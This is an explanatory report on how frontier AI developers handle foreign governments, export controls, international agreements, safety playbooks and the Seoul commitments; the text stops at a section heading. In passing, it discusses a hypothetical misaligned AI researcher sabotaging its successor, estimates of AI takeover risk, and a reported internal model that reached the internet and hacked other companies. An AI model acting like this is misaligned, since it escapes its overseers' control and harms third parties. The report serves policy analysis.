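# How AI developers deal with foreign governments and international safety processes

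## What choices does an AI developer face towards governments other than its own?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level in the world. The leading ones are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by the US company Alphabet. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax are some months behind, and the French company Mistral is a smaller European contender. Each developer answers first to its home government, that of the country where it has its headquarters, but also deals with many foreign governments.

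An AI developer faces three main choices in dealing with governments other than its own. The first is whether to tell allied governments what its newest models can do or leave them to find out. Allied governments are those with close security ties to the home government, which for a US developer include Britain, Japan and the members of the European Union. The second is whether to support or oppose chip export controls, the rules that limit the sale abroad of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. The third is whether to work for international agreements on AI that include China, argue against them, or stay out of the matter.

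These questions go beyond ordinary corporate policy if transformative AI is near. LessWrong's *Transformative AI*, an entry on a discussion forum where much of this vocabulary developed, defines the term as AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The wording comes from a 2016 post by Holden Karnofsky at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in which he estimated at least a 10% chance that such AI would arrive by 2036. A more practical test is whether AI can do most of the remote work that people do, including AI research. Research matters most here because AI that improves AI shortens the wait for the next model.

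Crunch time is the period of months, or at most a few years, just before transformative AI, when the largest decisions must be made under the most time pressure. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025 that once AI is rapidly speeding up AI research, there might by default be 12 months before systems become too powerful to control. This is a rough guess, and Cotra also mentioned windows of two and six years in the same interview. Some people doubt that there will be such a period. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes observers who see AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

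By late 2026 there was less reason to doubt that AI was speeding up AI research. The best evidence comes from an 11-week investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the current acceleration due to AI. The estimate is rough, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow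 down. Anthropic has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has.

### Why a private company has a foreign policy

An AI developer's choices towards foreign governments are partly commercial. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to a Chinese wire report on the company's share-offering documents (Eastmoney, *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场*, 2026). A company in that position must satisfy several regulators at once, and it can lose a market because of a dispute between two governments. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) describes the warnings about China in the same documents: Washington may restrict AI companies' dealings with Chinese customers, Beijing may respond by limiting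 access to American models, and stricter rules in the West may let competitors elsewhere grow faster.

AI developers also have a stake in foreign governments' trade policies, because their supply of computing power, or compute, depends on several countries. Training and running AI models takes large numbers of specialised chips in data centres, and no country makes these chips alone. The Californian company Nvidia designs many of the most powerful ones. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea run factories that can produce them, and the factories need machines from the United States and allied countries. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, called immersion lithography machines, which print circuits with deep ultraviolet light, the most significant chokepoint in making AI chips. US and Chinese developers also both use large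 amounts of compute in third countries.

The remaining reason is safety. If a careless developer's model helps somebody design a virus, the staff and customers of a careful developer in another country are as exposed as anyone else. Competition makes this worse, because a company that stops to fix a fault falls back relative to its rivals, and it will stop more readily if it has a comfortable lead. IFP estimates that US models are about eight months ahead of China's, a lead that rests on roughly ten times as much compute. It does not expect that lead to protect anyone forever. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability may be falling by a factor of ten or more each year, so dangerous abilities that only the leaders have today will eventually spread.

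A rival can also catch up without doing the research, for example by stealing the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Whoever has the weights can run the model on their own machines without paying to train it. IFP judges that AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing them. Lifland and colleagues think that if a US company soon trained an AI that could replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and maybe the weights too.

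The other way is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. The copier can do this without a break-in, by sending the stronger model a great many questions and training its own model on the answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Anthropic's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so by its account the three companies went through resellers. Anthropic made the attribution itself, based on network addresses, account data and some corroboration from industry partners. It also concluded that the episode strengthened the case for the chip export controls it already supported.

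### The three choices

A developer that wants to inform an allied government needs somebody there who can understand the information. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models, exist for this purpose. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce. An international network connects these and other national institutes.

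The European Union's AI Office is different because it enforces a law, the EU's AI Act. The Act comes with a code of practice on how developers can comply. A 2025 post on the AI Futures blog describes the code's requirements for companies whose models took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. They must send the AI Office their test results within three weeks of releasing a model in Europe, forecast when their models will reach the next level of risk, and report serious incidents within days. A company can avoid some of these requirements by persuading the office that its models are well behind the frontier.

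An allied government can make good use of information about a new model's dangerous capabilities. If the model makes it easier to break into power grids, grid operators would want to know before attackers do. The developer has to consider that details may leak to competitors, that bad findings may lead to regulation, and that its home government may not want the information shared abroad.

Governments impose chip export controls, but AI developers have a strong interest in them and can lobby for or against them. Developers are large buyers of the chips, and the controls hold back their competitors. IFP argues strategically for controls on the grounds that a larger US advantage in compute means a longer lead, which would give US companies time to move chips and people from the race into safety research, though they might not use it that way. A developer also profits when a rival runs short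 of chips, so its support for controls is weak evidence that they make anyone safer. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing controls because each restriction closes off customers. Developers and chip sellers can therefore be expected to disagree even when they share a home government.

An agreement that includes China raises the harder problem of verifying that each party is keeping its word. If two countries promise to limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI and only one complies, that country may end up worse off than with no agreement. Neither therefore has much reason to sign unless it can detect cheating. IFP describes several methods that might help. Meters on a data centre's power supply could indicate what type of work the chips are doing without revealing the data. Inspectors could rerun a small sample of the computations and compare the results with what the other side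 had declared. A trusted AI system could also read confidential records, report only whether a breach had occurred, and then have its memory wiped.

None of these methods is mature. IFP reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on them. They can also measure only the data centres that the other side has admitted to having. Finding hidden ones would require satellites and intelligence agencies.

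An AI developer can argue publicly for an international agreement, lend chips and engineers to people developing verification, and talk to its Chinese counterparts, though it cannot sign a treaty or run a spy satellite. It can also make voluntary promises alongside Chinese companies, as US companies did when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in 2024.

### What crunch time changes

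All of this is harder when time is short. The AI Futures post, whose publishers also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, describes a hypothetical in which the leading US company has just weeks to decide whether to hand its chips to a superhuman AI researcher. Nobody at the company fully understands the system, and it may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. A misaligned system could sabotage the design of its successor if the company trusts it, but holding back a trustworthy one could lose the lead over China and the safety research it might have done.

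A company in that position will not be opening its first conversation with a foreign regulator. It will use whatever contacts and plans it already has, which is why the post urges developers to plan early. It adds a more cynical reason, and to my mind a persuasive one:

 companies do not yet know which rules will favour them, so the plans they make now are likely to be fairer than the ones they would make later. The weeks in this scenario are a forecast, and Cotra's 12 months would leave more room. Even a year is short, though, for developing verification hardware that both sides trust. It is short for chip controls too, because they work by changing how many chips a country accumulates over several years.

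Developers may also stop releasing their best models. The AI Futures post predicts that the largest models will become very expensive to offer to the public, and that the chips used to serve customers could instead speed up research inside the company. European oversight depends heavily on release. The AI Office receives no report on a model that never reaches Europe. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its revenue or shut a model out of its market, but neither threat means much to a company that has stopped caring about European sales. Anthropic was far from that point in 2025, when a third of its revenue came from abroad.

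Developers already know things about their models that foreign governments do not. In 2026 a model that OpenAI was using only internally reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. IFP points out that neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose it. Where no law requires disclosure, a foreign government learns about such a model only if the developer chooses to tell it or something goes wrong in public.

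A developer may not be free to choose how it deals with foreign governments. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) reported in July that governments increasingly want a say in when frontier models are released and who may use them. A home government can impose model export controls, which are orders that limit foreign access to an AI model, and the US government used this power in its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. The AI Futures post predicts that security will tighten further as transformative AI approaches, perhaps until a company's engineers can no longer discuss their safety plans with outside experts. At that stage, a US developer that wanted to brief the British or Japanese government might need permission from its own. It has more freedom to brief them earlier, but its findings are then less alarming and foreign governments have less reason to act on them.

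## What do published playbooks tell developers to do about other countries?

A playbook is a published plan or checklist of what a developer should do as it approaches transformative AI. It is for the people running the company, who have to decide what to attempt first and what to give up. A safety framework, by contrast, is a policy that outsiders can hold a developer to. It states which severe risks the developer tests for and how it will respond when a model reaches a threshold.

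Holden Karnofsky wrote an early playbook in 2022. Sam Bowman of Anthropic followed in 2024, and the safety researcher Josh Clymer and the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, did so in 2025. These playbooks contain plenty of advice on rival companies and theft by foreign states, less on international agreements, very little on allied governments, and none on chip export controls.

### A company with a world agency beside it

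Karnofsky asked what a fictional company called Magma, a name he took from Ajeya Cotra, should do if transformative AI arrived in a world otherwise much like the present one. In his scenario, Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year, and it expects to have six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy a comparable system.

Alongside Magma, Karnofsky imagines an international AI agency, which he calls IAIA after the International Atomic Energy Agency. It might be a nonprofit that monitors companies with their permission, or a treaty organisation with the power to shut projects down. He assumes that the company and the agency both mean well and trust each other. He admits that this is optimistic, and that if Magma were less trusting, it would have to rely on measures it could take without anyone else's cooperation. No agency with such powers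 exists in December 2026, so real developers already have to rely on those measures.

Before Magma has systems that are both powerful and safe, Karnofsky wants it to protect its weights, make deals with rival companies (including mergers), and give away what he calls public goods, which include evidence about how dangerous misaligned AI is, methods for reducing the danger, and briefings. He thinks Magma can spread information widely if it mainly helps make AI safer, but should be wary of spreading information that would mainly help others build AI faster. When information does both, as much of it does, he would share it case by case with actors who are likely to take safety seriously.

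This is the closest the scenario comes to advice on allied governments. Recipients are chosen by how cautious they are, not by nationality, so Magma could share with a careful foreign safety institute but not with a careless competitor in its own city. Karnofsky doesn't say how Magma should judge caution, or what it should do if its home government forbids the sharing.

He is bolder about international agreements. Once Magma has AI that it can trust, it might sell or give away tools for finding security holes. Access might be limited to states that let the agency monitor their AI projects, which would give governments a practical reason to join an agreement. If gentler measures fail, the agency and Magma might both urge governments to suppress dangerous projects anywhere in the world, by cyberattack or the threat of military force if necessary.

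Karnofsky thinks that whoever takes such a message to a government should already know the people there well. An unprepared official might conclude that the country should deploy the most advanced AI it can before its rivals do. Officials in an allied country could react the same way, so a developer has a reason to build relationships there before it has anything alarming to report. In 2022, he thought companies should be building such relationships and working out whom they would approach if transformative AI turned out to be close.

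Chips come up mainly in footnotes. Karnofsky speculates that they could carry features that let outsiders monitor their use or even switch them off, and that parties could give each other access to these features. He compares this to the Treaty on Open Skies, whose members allowed surveillance flights over one another's territory. Such access would help check on a rival that already has chips, whereas export controls are meant to stop a rival from getting them. The United States introduced its broad controls on chip sales to China only in October 2022, which may excuse the lack of attention to chips in a scenario from that year, but not in the later playbooks.

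Karnofsky's premises could be used to argue for chip controls. In his later *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he argues that a small lead for cautious actors could grow into a large and compounding advantage. Anyone who thinks American companies are the cautious ones might then want to keep chips from Chinese companies. However, the 2022 scenario does not mention China and distinguishes only between more and less careful actors.

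### Foreign states as thieves

*The Checklist* (2024) sets out what Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, thought Anthropic or a similar developer would need to accomplish. He stressed that the list does not commit Anthropic to anything and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points.

Bowman assumes that AI able to replace people in all remote work is possible and will probably arrive this decade, in political and business conditions not wildly different from those of 2024. He also assumes that this AI could speed up AI research enough to produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. The three chapters of his list cover preparation, the period when AI is good enough to do much of the safety research, and life after transformative AI.

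Bowman discusses foreign governments mainly as potential attackers. Anthropic's safety framework sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own security standard. Early transformative AI would probably need the ASL-4 standard, which requires the company to withstand all but the most sophisticated state attacks. In the second chapter of Bowman's plan, the company would have to meet ASL-5 and withstand even those. Bowman expects the weights of such models to be among the most sought-after resources in history. Protecting them may mean cutting machines off from outside networks, which would make work much harder for the researchers who use them.

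The checklist has no item on briefing allied governments. Bowman does want the company to work with governments and other bodies on outside defences, such as better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, and to turn early signs of danger into simple demonstrations that policymakers can understand. Bowman does not limit this work to the United States, so it could include briefing a British grid operator, though the checklist does not suggest that.

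Bowman says more about having outsiders judge a developer's decisions. Anthropic's board makes the final decision on risky choices, with support from a trust and outside partners. To make this process more credible, Bowman would have the company commit to defer to third parties, possibly including government bodies, once they are competent enough. He calls the shortage of such organisations the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic cannot directly solve. They would need to be so widely trusted, across ideological lines, that a developer who avoided all of them would look suspicious. He thinks Anthropic can do little to create them because they must be independent of the companies they judge.

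Bowman does not discuss trust across national lines, which is harder to earn. A body that satisfied both American parties might still not be trusted in Brussels, let alone Beijing. The same problem affects his third chapter, which he deliberately leaves without tasks. He hopes the company will have few big decisions left to make by then. If any remain, he thinks it should help place them with institutions that have the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them well. A US administration has a democratic mandate from Americans, but people in Japan or Kenya would also be affected by its decisions. Bowman allows that the right institutions may not exist yet, so an international one would fit his wording.

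Bowman puts staying near the frontier close to the top of his list and warns that a company without enough compute loses most of its chance to contribute to safety. He does not ask who else should be able to buy chips.

Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, wrote a long reply beneath Bowman's post. One of his two main complaints was that the strongest security comes too late. He argued that once AI makes research more than five times as productive, a rival state will make stealing that AI a top priority. The company should therefore already have SL5 protection, the highest of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. He reads Bowman's ASL-4 standard as roughly SL4, which is enough to stop a state's routine attacks but not its best ones. The gap might last only months, but the weights would first become worth a major intelligence operation during that time.

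Greenblatt concedes that SL5 would be a heavy burden, particularly for a company that had to introduce it quickly. It would also make foreign contacts harder, because British or Japanese testers cannot easily examine a model on machines that almost nobody is allowed to use. A company that follows Greenblatt's advice therefore needs to agree on secure access with allied institutes before it introduces SL5. Neither he nor Bowman discusses this.

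Greenblatt's other complaint was that Bowman's plan had no clear ending, beyond solving alignment almost perfectly and letting governments take over. Greenblatt would pause once AI was roughly as capable as the best human experts. If people could trust these systems enough to defer to them, the systems could work out what to do next. He wanted a delay of perhaps five years or more before anyone built anything far smarter. A company cannot secure that delay alone, because its rivals would keep going.

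Greenblatt proposed using huge amounts of AI labour to gain time. Some of it would go into demonstrating dangerous capabilities to people who worry about national security, so that governments become willing to give up more for an agreement. The rest would make an agreement easier to achieve. AI systems could improve satellite tracking of data centres, develop better verification methods, and find new incentives for countries to join or easier ways to enforce the rules against those that refuse.

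This is the most concrete suggestion in any of these playbooks for what a company could contribute to an international agreement. Too few people work on verification, and a leading developer will have more AI systems to lend for the research than anyone else. The other side would still have to trust what those systems design, which is awkward when they come from a rival country. The company would also have to divert chips from the race to verification while it still fears losing.

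Another commenter in the same discussion set out the case for racing, though he did not accept all of its premises. On this view, if one company has built transformative AI, others probably have too or soon will, and most of them will be less careful. Unless somebody ends this dangerous period, one of them will eventually hand its research to a system that nobody has made safe, so the careful company has to build superhuman AI first. The argument fails if coordination is feasible. Greenblatt's proposal is an attempt to make it feasible, but Greenblatt had not shown that it would work in time.

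A year later, he seemed reluctant to count on international cooperation. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) ranks possible futures by how much political will there is to address that risk. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and allows about ten years for safety work, and he puts the risk of an AI takeover under it at 7%. In the worst case, Plan E, hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort, and he puts the risk at 75%. These are personal estimates, but they imply that an international agreement would greatly reduce the risk. He still recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, which depend on the leaders and staff of AI companies.

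### When to stop together

In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, Josh Clymer (2025) reuses the name Magma for a company within a few months of the frontier. His Magma's only aim is to reduce the chance that AI systems or a group of people will disempower democratic governments. Clymer assumes that AI will be able to automate AI research within three years of early 2025, and that vastly superhuman systems might follow within another year. He is unsure how hard it will be to make them safe.

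The plan runs until Magma reaches one of three outcomes. It may hand its research over to AI systems that are at least as capable and trustworthy as its own staff. It may join the other frontier developers in a long coordinated pause, such as one of more than four months. Or it may slow down alone and let the others overtake it, which Clymer calls self-destruction.

Clymer says Magma should always take a coordinated pause if a successful one is plausible. If a pause is unlikely, Magma should go on to automate its research as long as it is keeping up with the leaders. If it is about to fall decisively behind, it should self-destruct and put far more of its resources into safety. Clymer holds his advice on what to do without a pause only weakly.

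He also suggests that Magma can make a pause more plausible by agreeing with other developers in advance on what would trigger a slowdown, keeping lines of communication open, and adopting and improving methods for verifying agreements. To reduce the amount of dangerous AI in the world, which he calls nonproliferation, Magma can secure its own software and offer to share the benefits of AI so that others have less reason to race.

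Clymer writes about "other developers" without asking which country they are in, which hides much of the difficulty. Two American companies that want to slow down together may have to worry about competition law. An American and a Chinese company would also need their governments, which distrust each other, to agree. A pause among American companies alone would be safe only while their lead over China lasted, so a lead of some months might allow a short pause but not one of several years.

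Clymer advises Magma to build more capable AI as fast as it can until AI speeds up its software research at least threefold. Until then, Magma should give up no more than about 5% of its speed for safety. He argues that early systems are not very dangerous and that there is too little political will for one company's restraint to slow the others. Being near the front also brings money, evidence about risks and influence with governments. After that point, the downsides of speed grow, and Magma should start to steer towards one of the three outcomes.

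Clymer estimates that a threefold speed-up in software research would make overall AI progress perhaps 1.5 times as fast. METR's rough estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was about twice as fast. If that is close to right, Anthropic has already passed the point where Clymer's advice to scale aggressively stops applying, and a developer following his plan should now be trying to find out whether a coordinated pause is possible.

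A company that self-destructs may struggle to persuade foreign governments. Clymer argues that a company that is falling behind can free chips and people for safety work by dropping out, and that its warnings become more credible because nobody can accuse it of trying to slow the leader down so that it can catch up. One commenter on Clymer's post guessed that there was a 15% chance that the major players would listen if OpenAI, then in the lead, shut down and explained why, but expected them to ignore a company further back, such as Anthropic or DeepSeek. Another thought that the company should spend its remaining assets on safety instead of closing. A foreign government would be even harder to persuade, because it would also have to believe that the abandoned work had not moved to another American company.

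Clymer barely mentions allied governments in the plan. He lists strengthening "democratic militaries" among the ways to defend against dangerous AI, and he wants government agencies involved early in security because they have long experience breaking into companies and know methods they keep secret. He does not discuss briefing a foreign government. He would have Magma press chip manufacturers for built-in security features, but he does not discuss who should be allowed to buy the chips.

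### Coordination first

Of the four playbooks, only the 2025 post on the AI Futures blog makes coordinating with other companies and governments its first recommendation to developers. The aim is to stop the race towards superintelligence, with planning and transparency as the fallback if that fails. The post is also the only one to name China as a party to an agreement, which it recommends to keep the race between the US and China from escalating into war.

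However, the first recommendation takes up only one sentence. The AI Futures Project does not explain whom a chief executive should call, what to offer, or how to tell when coordination has failed and the fallback applies. Nearly all of its practical advice concerns the fallback. It advises companies to decide in advance which risks they will run and what evidence would convince them that a model is safe. It also advises them to give real influence over those decisions to someone who does not profit from going ahead, at minimum a safety officer whom the company must consult.

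The AI Futures Project wants companies to keep government officials informed of their internal capabilities and security all along, even as the gap widens between the models they use privately and those they sell. The alternative it describes is a company calling the President at midnight after it has just built a superhuman AI researcher. The case for transparency is that a company cannot by itself bind its competitors, negotiate with China, or pool the country's scarce experts and chips. Governments can do these things, but officials need time to build up staff and understanding.

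In the post, that call goes to Washington. The post welcomes the EU's Code of Practice as a modest step, but argues that only a developer's home government will have enough power to enforce rules once transformative AI is close. The EU controls less than 7% of the world's AI compute, so a company could leave Europe without losing much hardware. This is a good reason to put the home government first for enforcement, but a weaker reason to leave allied governments uninformed, since they can act on a warning even if they cannot fine anyone. The post does not cover chip export controls.

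### In 2026 the advice went mostly to governments

Playbooks from 2026 that advise developers on these choices are hard to find. Much of that year's advice was for governments. The AI Futures Project also turned to governments with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which, Semafor reported, calls for the US and China to cooperate on a temporary pause. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) advises policymakers on negotiating international agreements, funding verification research, and deciding whether and how to deter another country from scaling up automated research.

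IFP made 23 recommendations in August 2026, and only the first is for AI companies. IFP assigns chip controls to Congress and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs them. It assigns talks with China to the US government, and work on shared guidelines to countries with national AI institutes. Companies would support verification through a consortium, led by CAISI, that would build prototypes, test hardware and eventually a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify.

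IFP asks companies to publish more about how AI research is changing. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls on staff to press their leaders to share technical information, including how data and model design relate to a model's abilities, and to try to revive this sharing as an industry norm. Its reasoning is that the leading companies in the US and China probably know most of this information already, so publishing it is unlikely to change the balance between them.

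This would inform allied governments without the company having to decide which to trust, but it works only for information that is safe for anyone to have. A company would still need a private channel for details of a dangerous new capability.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) comes closer to that problem. It recommends that governments with frontier developers encourage them to build "differential access" schemes. These would let allied states' national cybersecurity agencies, critical infrastructure operators and cyber incident response teams keep their access to a model, or get priority, even if the developer or its government restricted access for others. The advice is for governments, but a developer could adopt much of it on its own initiative. It could decide now which foreign defenders it would want to protect and ask its home government to agree.

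According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 company employees signed a letter in July 2026 on pacing automated AI research, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools for a slowdown. The letter is not a plan for what either company would do if the government declined.

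### Why the playbooks leave gaps

The table sets the advice beside the three choices. "Silent" means that the author gives developers no advice on the point.

| Playbook | Informing allied governments | Chip export controls | Agreements that include China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky (2022) | Share sensitive safety information with cautious actors; allies not singled out | Silent | Work with an international agency that monitors AI projects; China not named |
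| Bowman (2024) | Silent, though outside judges might include government bodies | Silent | Silent |
| Greenblatt's reply (2024) | Silent | Silent | Use AI labour to make verification and enforcement cheaper; China not named |
| Clymer (2025) | Silent | Silent | Choose a long coordinated pause whenever one is plausible; China not named |
| AI Futures Project (2025) | Be transparent to governments, above all the home government | Silent | Coordinate to stop the race; governments must negotiate a US–China agreement |
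| IFP (2026), advice to companies | Publish technical information for everyone | Silent; asks Congress to tighten them | Silent; asks the US government to use its dialogue with China |

Most of the gaps in the playbooks make sense if one assumes a single friendly home government. Under that assumption, a developer tells its government what it has found, and the government warns its allies, sets the rules on chips and negotiates with China. The AI Futures Project comes closest to stating this assumption, and Bowman's hope that legitimate institutions will take over the last decisions is consistent with it. The assumption became harder to make in June 2026, when the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models. A home government may not want to share information that the developer thinks its allies need.

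Karnofsky and Clymer also don't say which country Magma is based in. They left this out so that their advice would apply to any careful company, but without a home country, Magma has no allied governments and can't tell whether chip controls hold back its rivals or itself. A Chinese developer could follow most of Clymer's plan as written but would reach very different conclusions about export controls.

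What a playbook covers also depends on its author's expertise. Bowman acknowledges that his work tilts the checklist towards technical research. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Rohin Shah et al., 2025), also concentrates on technical answers. It identifies four areas of risk, including "structural" risks that come from how many people and organisations interact, but focuses on misuse and misalignment. *What AI companies should do* lists steps that its author thinks a responsible developer should take on its own, whatever its competitors do.

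None of this fully explains why the playbooks don't discuss chip export controls. A company cannot impose them, but it can lobby for them, and Clymer tells Magma to advocate for helpful regulation. Anthropic argues for the controls in a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028. A more likely explanation is that the controls serve one of the playbooks' goals, by keeping less careful rivals further behind, but may hinder another, by making China less willing to join a pause. An author who prioritizes a coordinated pause, as Clymer does, would have to decide which effect is larger.

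## What did companies promise at Seoul, and to which governments?

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of public promises by companies, at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The commitments are voluntary and include no penalty for a company that breaks them.

Sixteen companies signed at first, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Three days before the summit opened, the UK government added four more companies, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported.

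| Home government | Signed in May 2024 | Added by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu (now also Z.ai) | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

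### Three outcomes and eight paragraphs

AGORA's archive of AI policy documents includes the full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which groups eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes.

The first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. Under paragraph I, they assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Under paragraph II, they set thresholds, meaning levels of severe risk that would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and monitor how close each model is to them. Paragraph III covers the safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights. Paragraph IV covers what a company does when a model reaches a threshold, and in paragraph V companies promise to keep improving in all these areas.

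The second outcome is accountability. In paragraph VI, companies agree to assign people and resources to keeping the promises. The third is transparency. Companies agree in paragraph VII to publish how they are carrying out the other commitments, and in paragraph VIII to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in judging their risks and their adherence to their own frameworks. A company that involves no outsiders could apparently satisfy paragraph VIII by saying so.

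The strongest promise, in paragraph IV, is that in extreme cases a company will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. Because this covers development as well as release, it applies to models that a company uses only internally, which will matter most during crunch time.

However, each company chooses its own thresholds, tests its own models, and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The preamble also allows companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve if the companies explain the changes publicly. This could mean only that companies may refine their methods as the science improves, or it could mean that they may also rewrite their promise to stop.

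### Which governments the promises reach

Three of the eight paragraphs mention home governments. When companies assess risks, they should consider the results of outside tests, such as those by independent evaluators, their home governments, or other bodies those governments approve. When they set thresholds, they should take input from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate", and align them with relevant international agreements that their home governments have joined.

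Under the remaining clause, a company need not publish information if doing so would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* pointed out how far this limits public transparency. The company should still share this information with trusted actors, including its home government or a body appointed for the purpose, but again only "as appropriate".

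Suppose OpenAI, Mistral, Naver and Zhipu each found that a new model made it much easier to break into power grids, and each judged the details too dangerous to publish. OpenAI's home government is the US government, so it might brief CAISI. Mistral's is the French government. The EU is not a country, so Mistral's duties to the AI Office come from EU law, not the Seoul commitments. Naver would brief the South Korean government and Zhipu the Chinese one. An attacker could use any of the four models against a grid anywhere, but OpenAI would have no obligation to warn France or South Korea, and Zhipu would have none to warn anyone outside China.

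"Trusted actors" is an open-ended phrase, so OpenAI could count the British AI Security Institute as one. A developer that wants to brief an ally can therefore cite the commitments as support, but the ally can't use them to demand a briefing, because the developer decides whom it trusts and what is appropriate.

Although Britain helped to create the commitments, it is not clearly the home government of any signatory. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the British announcement lists "Google / Google DeepMind" as one signatory, and TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* gives Google's country as the United States. It is unclear from the text of the commitments whether DeepMind counts as a separate organisation. If it does, its home government would be Britain's, and it should share its confidential information with that government.

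The clause on international agreements also has different effects in different countries. At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU said they would try to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The United States and Britain were among them, but China was not. Any resulting thresholds would matter for OpenAI's framework, but Zhipu could ignore them and still keep its promise.

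### What Zhipu's signature meant

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. At the time, it ranked third in China by market share among companies that sell language models to businesses. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies, and he thought their absence did not necessarily show a lack of interest.

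Zhipu, a Chinese developer, accepted the same wording as OpenAI and Anthropic, including the promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks could not be kept below set thresholds. MiniMax and 01.AI later did the same. The Chinese government made no promise, though, and foreign governments gained no right to information about Zhipu's models. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are also leading Chinese developers, have never signed.

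Those two companies joined a domestic scheme instead. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which an industry alliance had drawn up under the guidance of China's industry ministry. Singer found that some of the language was identical to Seoul's, including promises to test models for severe threats and to be open about their limits. The Chinese commitments go further on data security and open-source models, while the Seoul commitments concentrate on red lines and on what a company does when it reaches one. The domestic scheme therefore gives American developers less assurance that their Chinese rivals would stop at a dangerous threshold, although official backing may make Chinese companies take it more seriously.

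*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments by October 2025, and that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of China's domestic commitments. A reader objected in a comment on the article that the second round was only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and other companies had already disclosed how they were carrying out the first. The closest Chinese equivalent to a Seoul framework came from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory that had not signed the Seoul commitments. It published a detailed process for managing frontier risks with the Beijing organisation Concordia AI in July 2025.

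In October 2025, Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Nobody in the corporate leadership of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind signed it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit and a panel of experts grade nine AI companies. The index also found that Zhipu still had no published safety framework in June 2026.

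### Who published a framework

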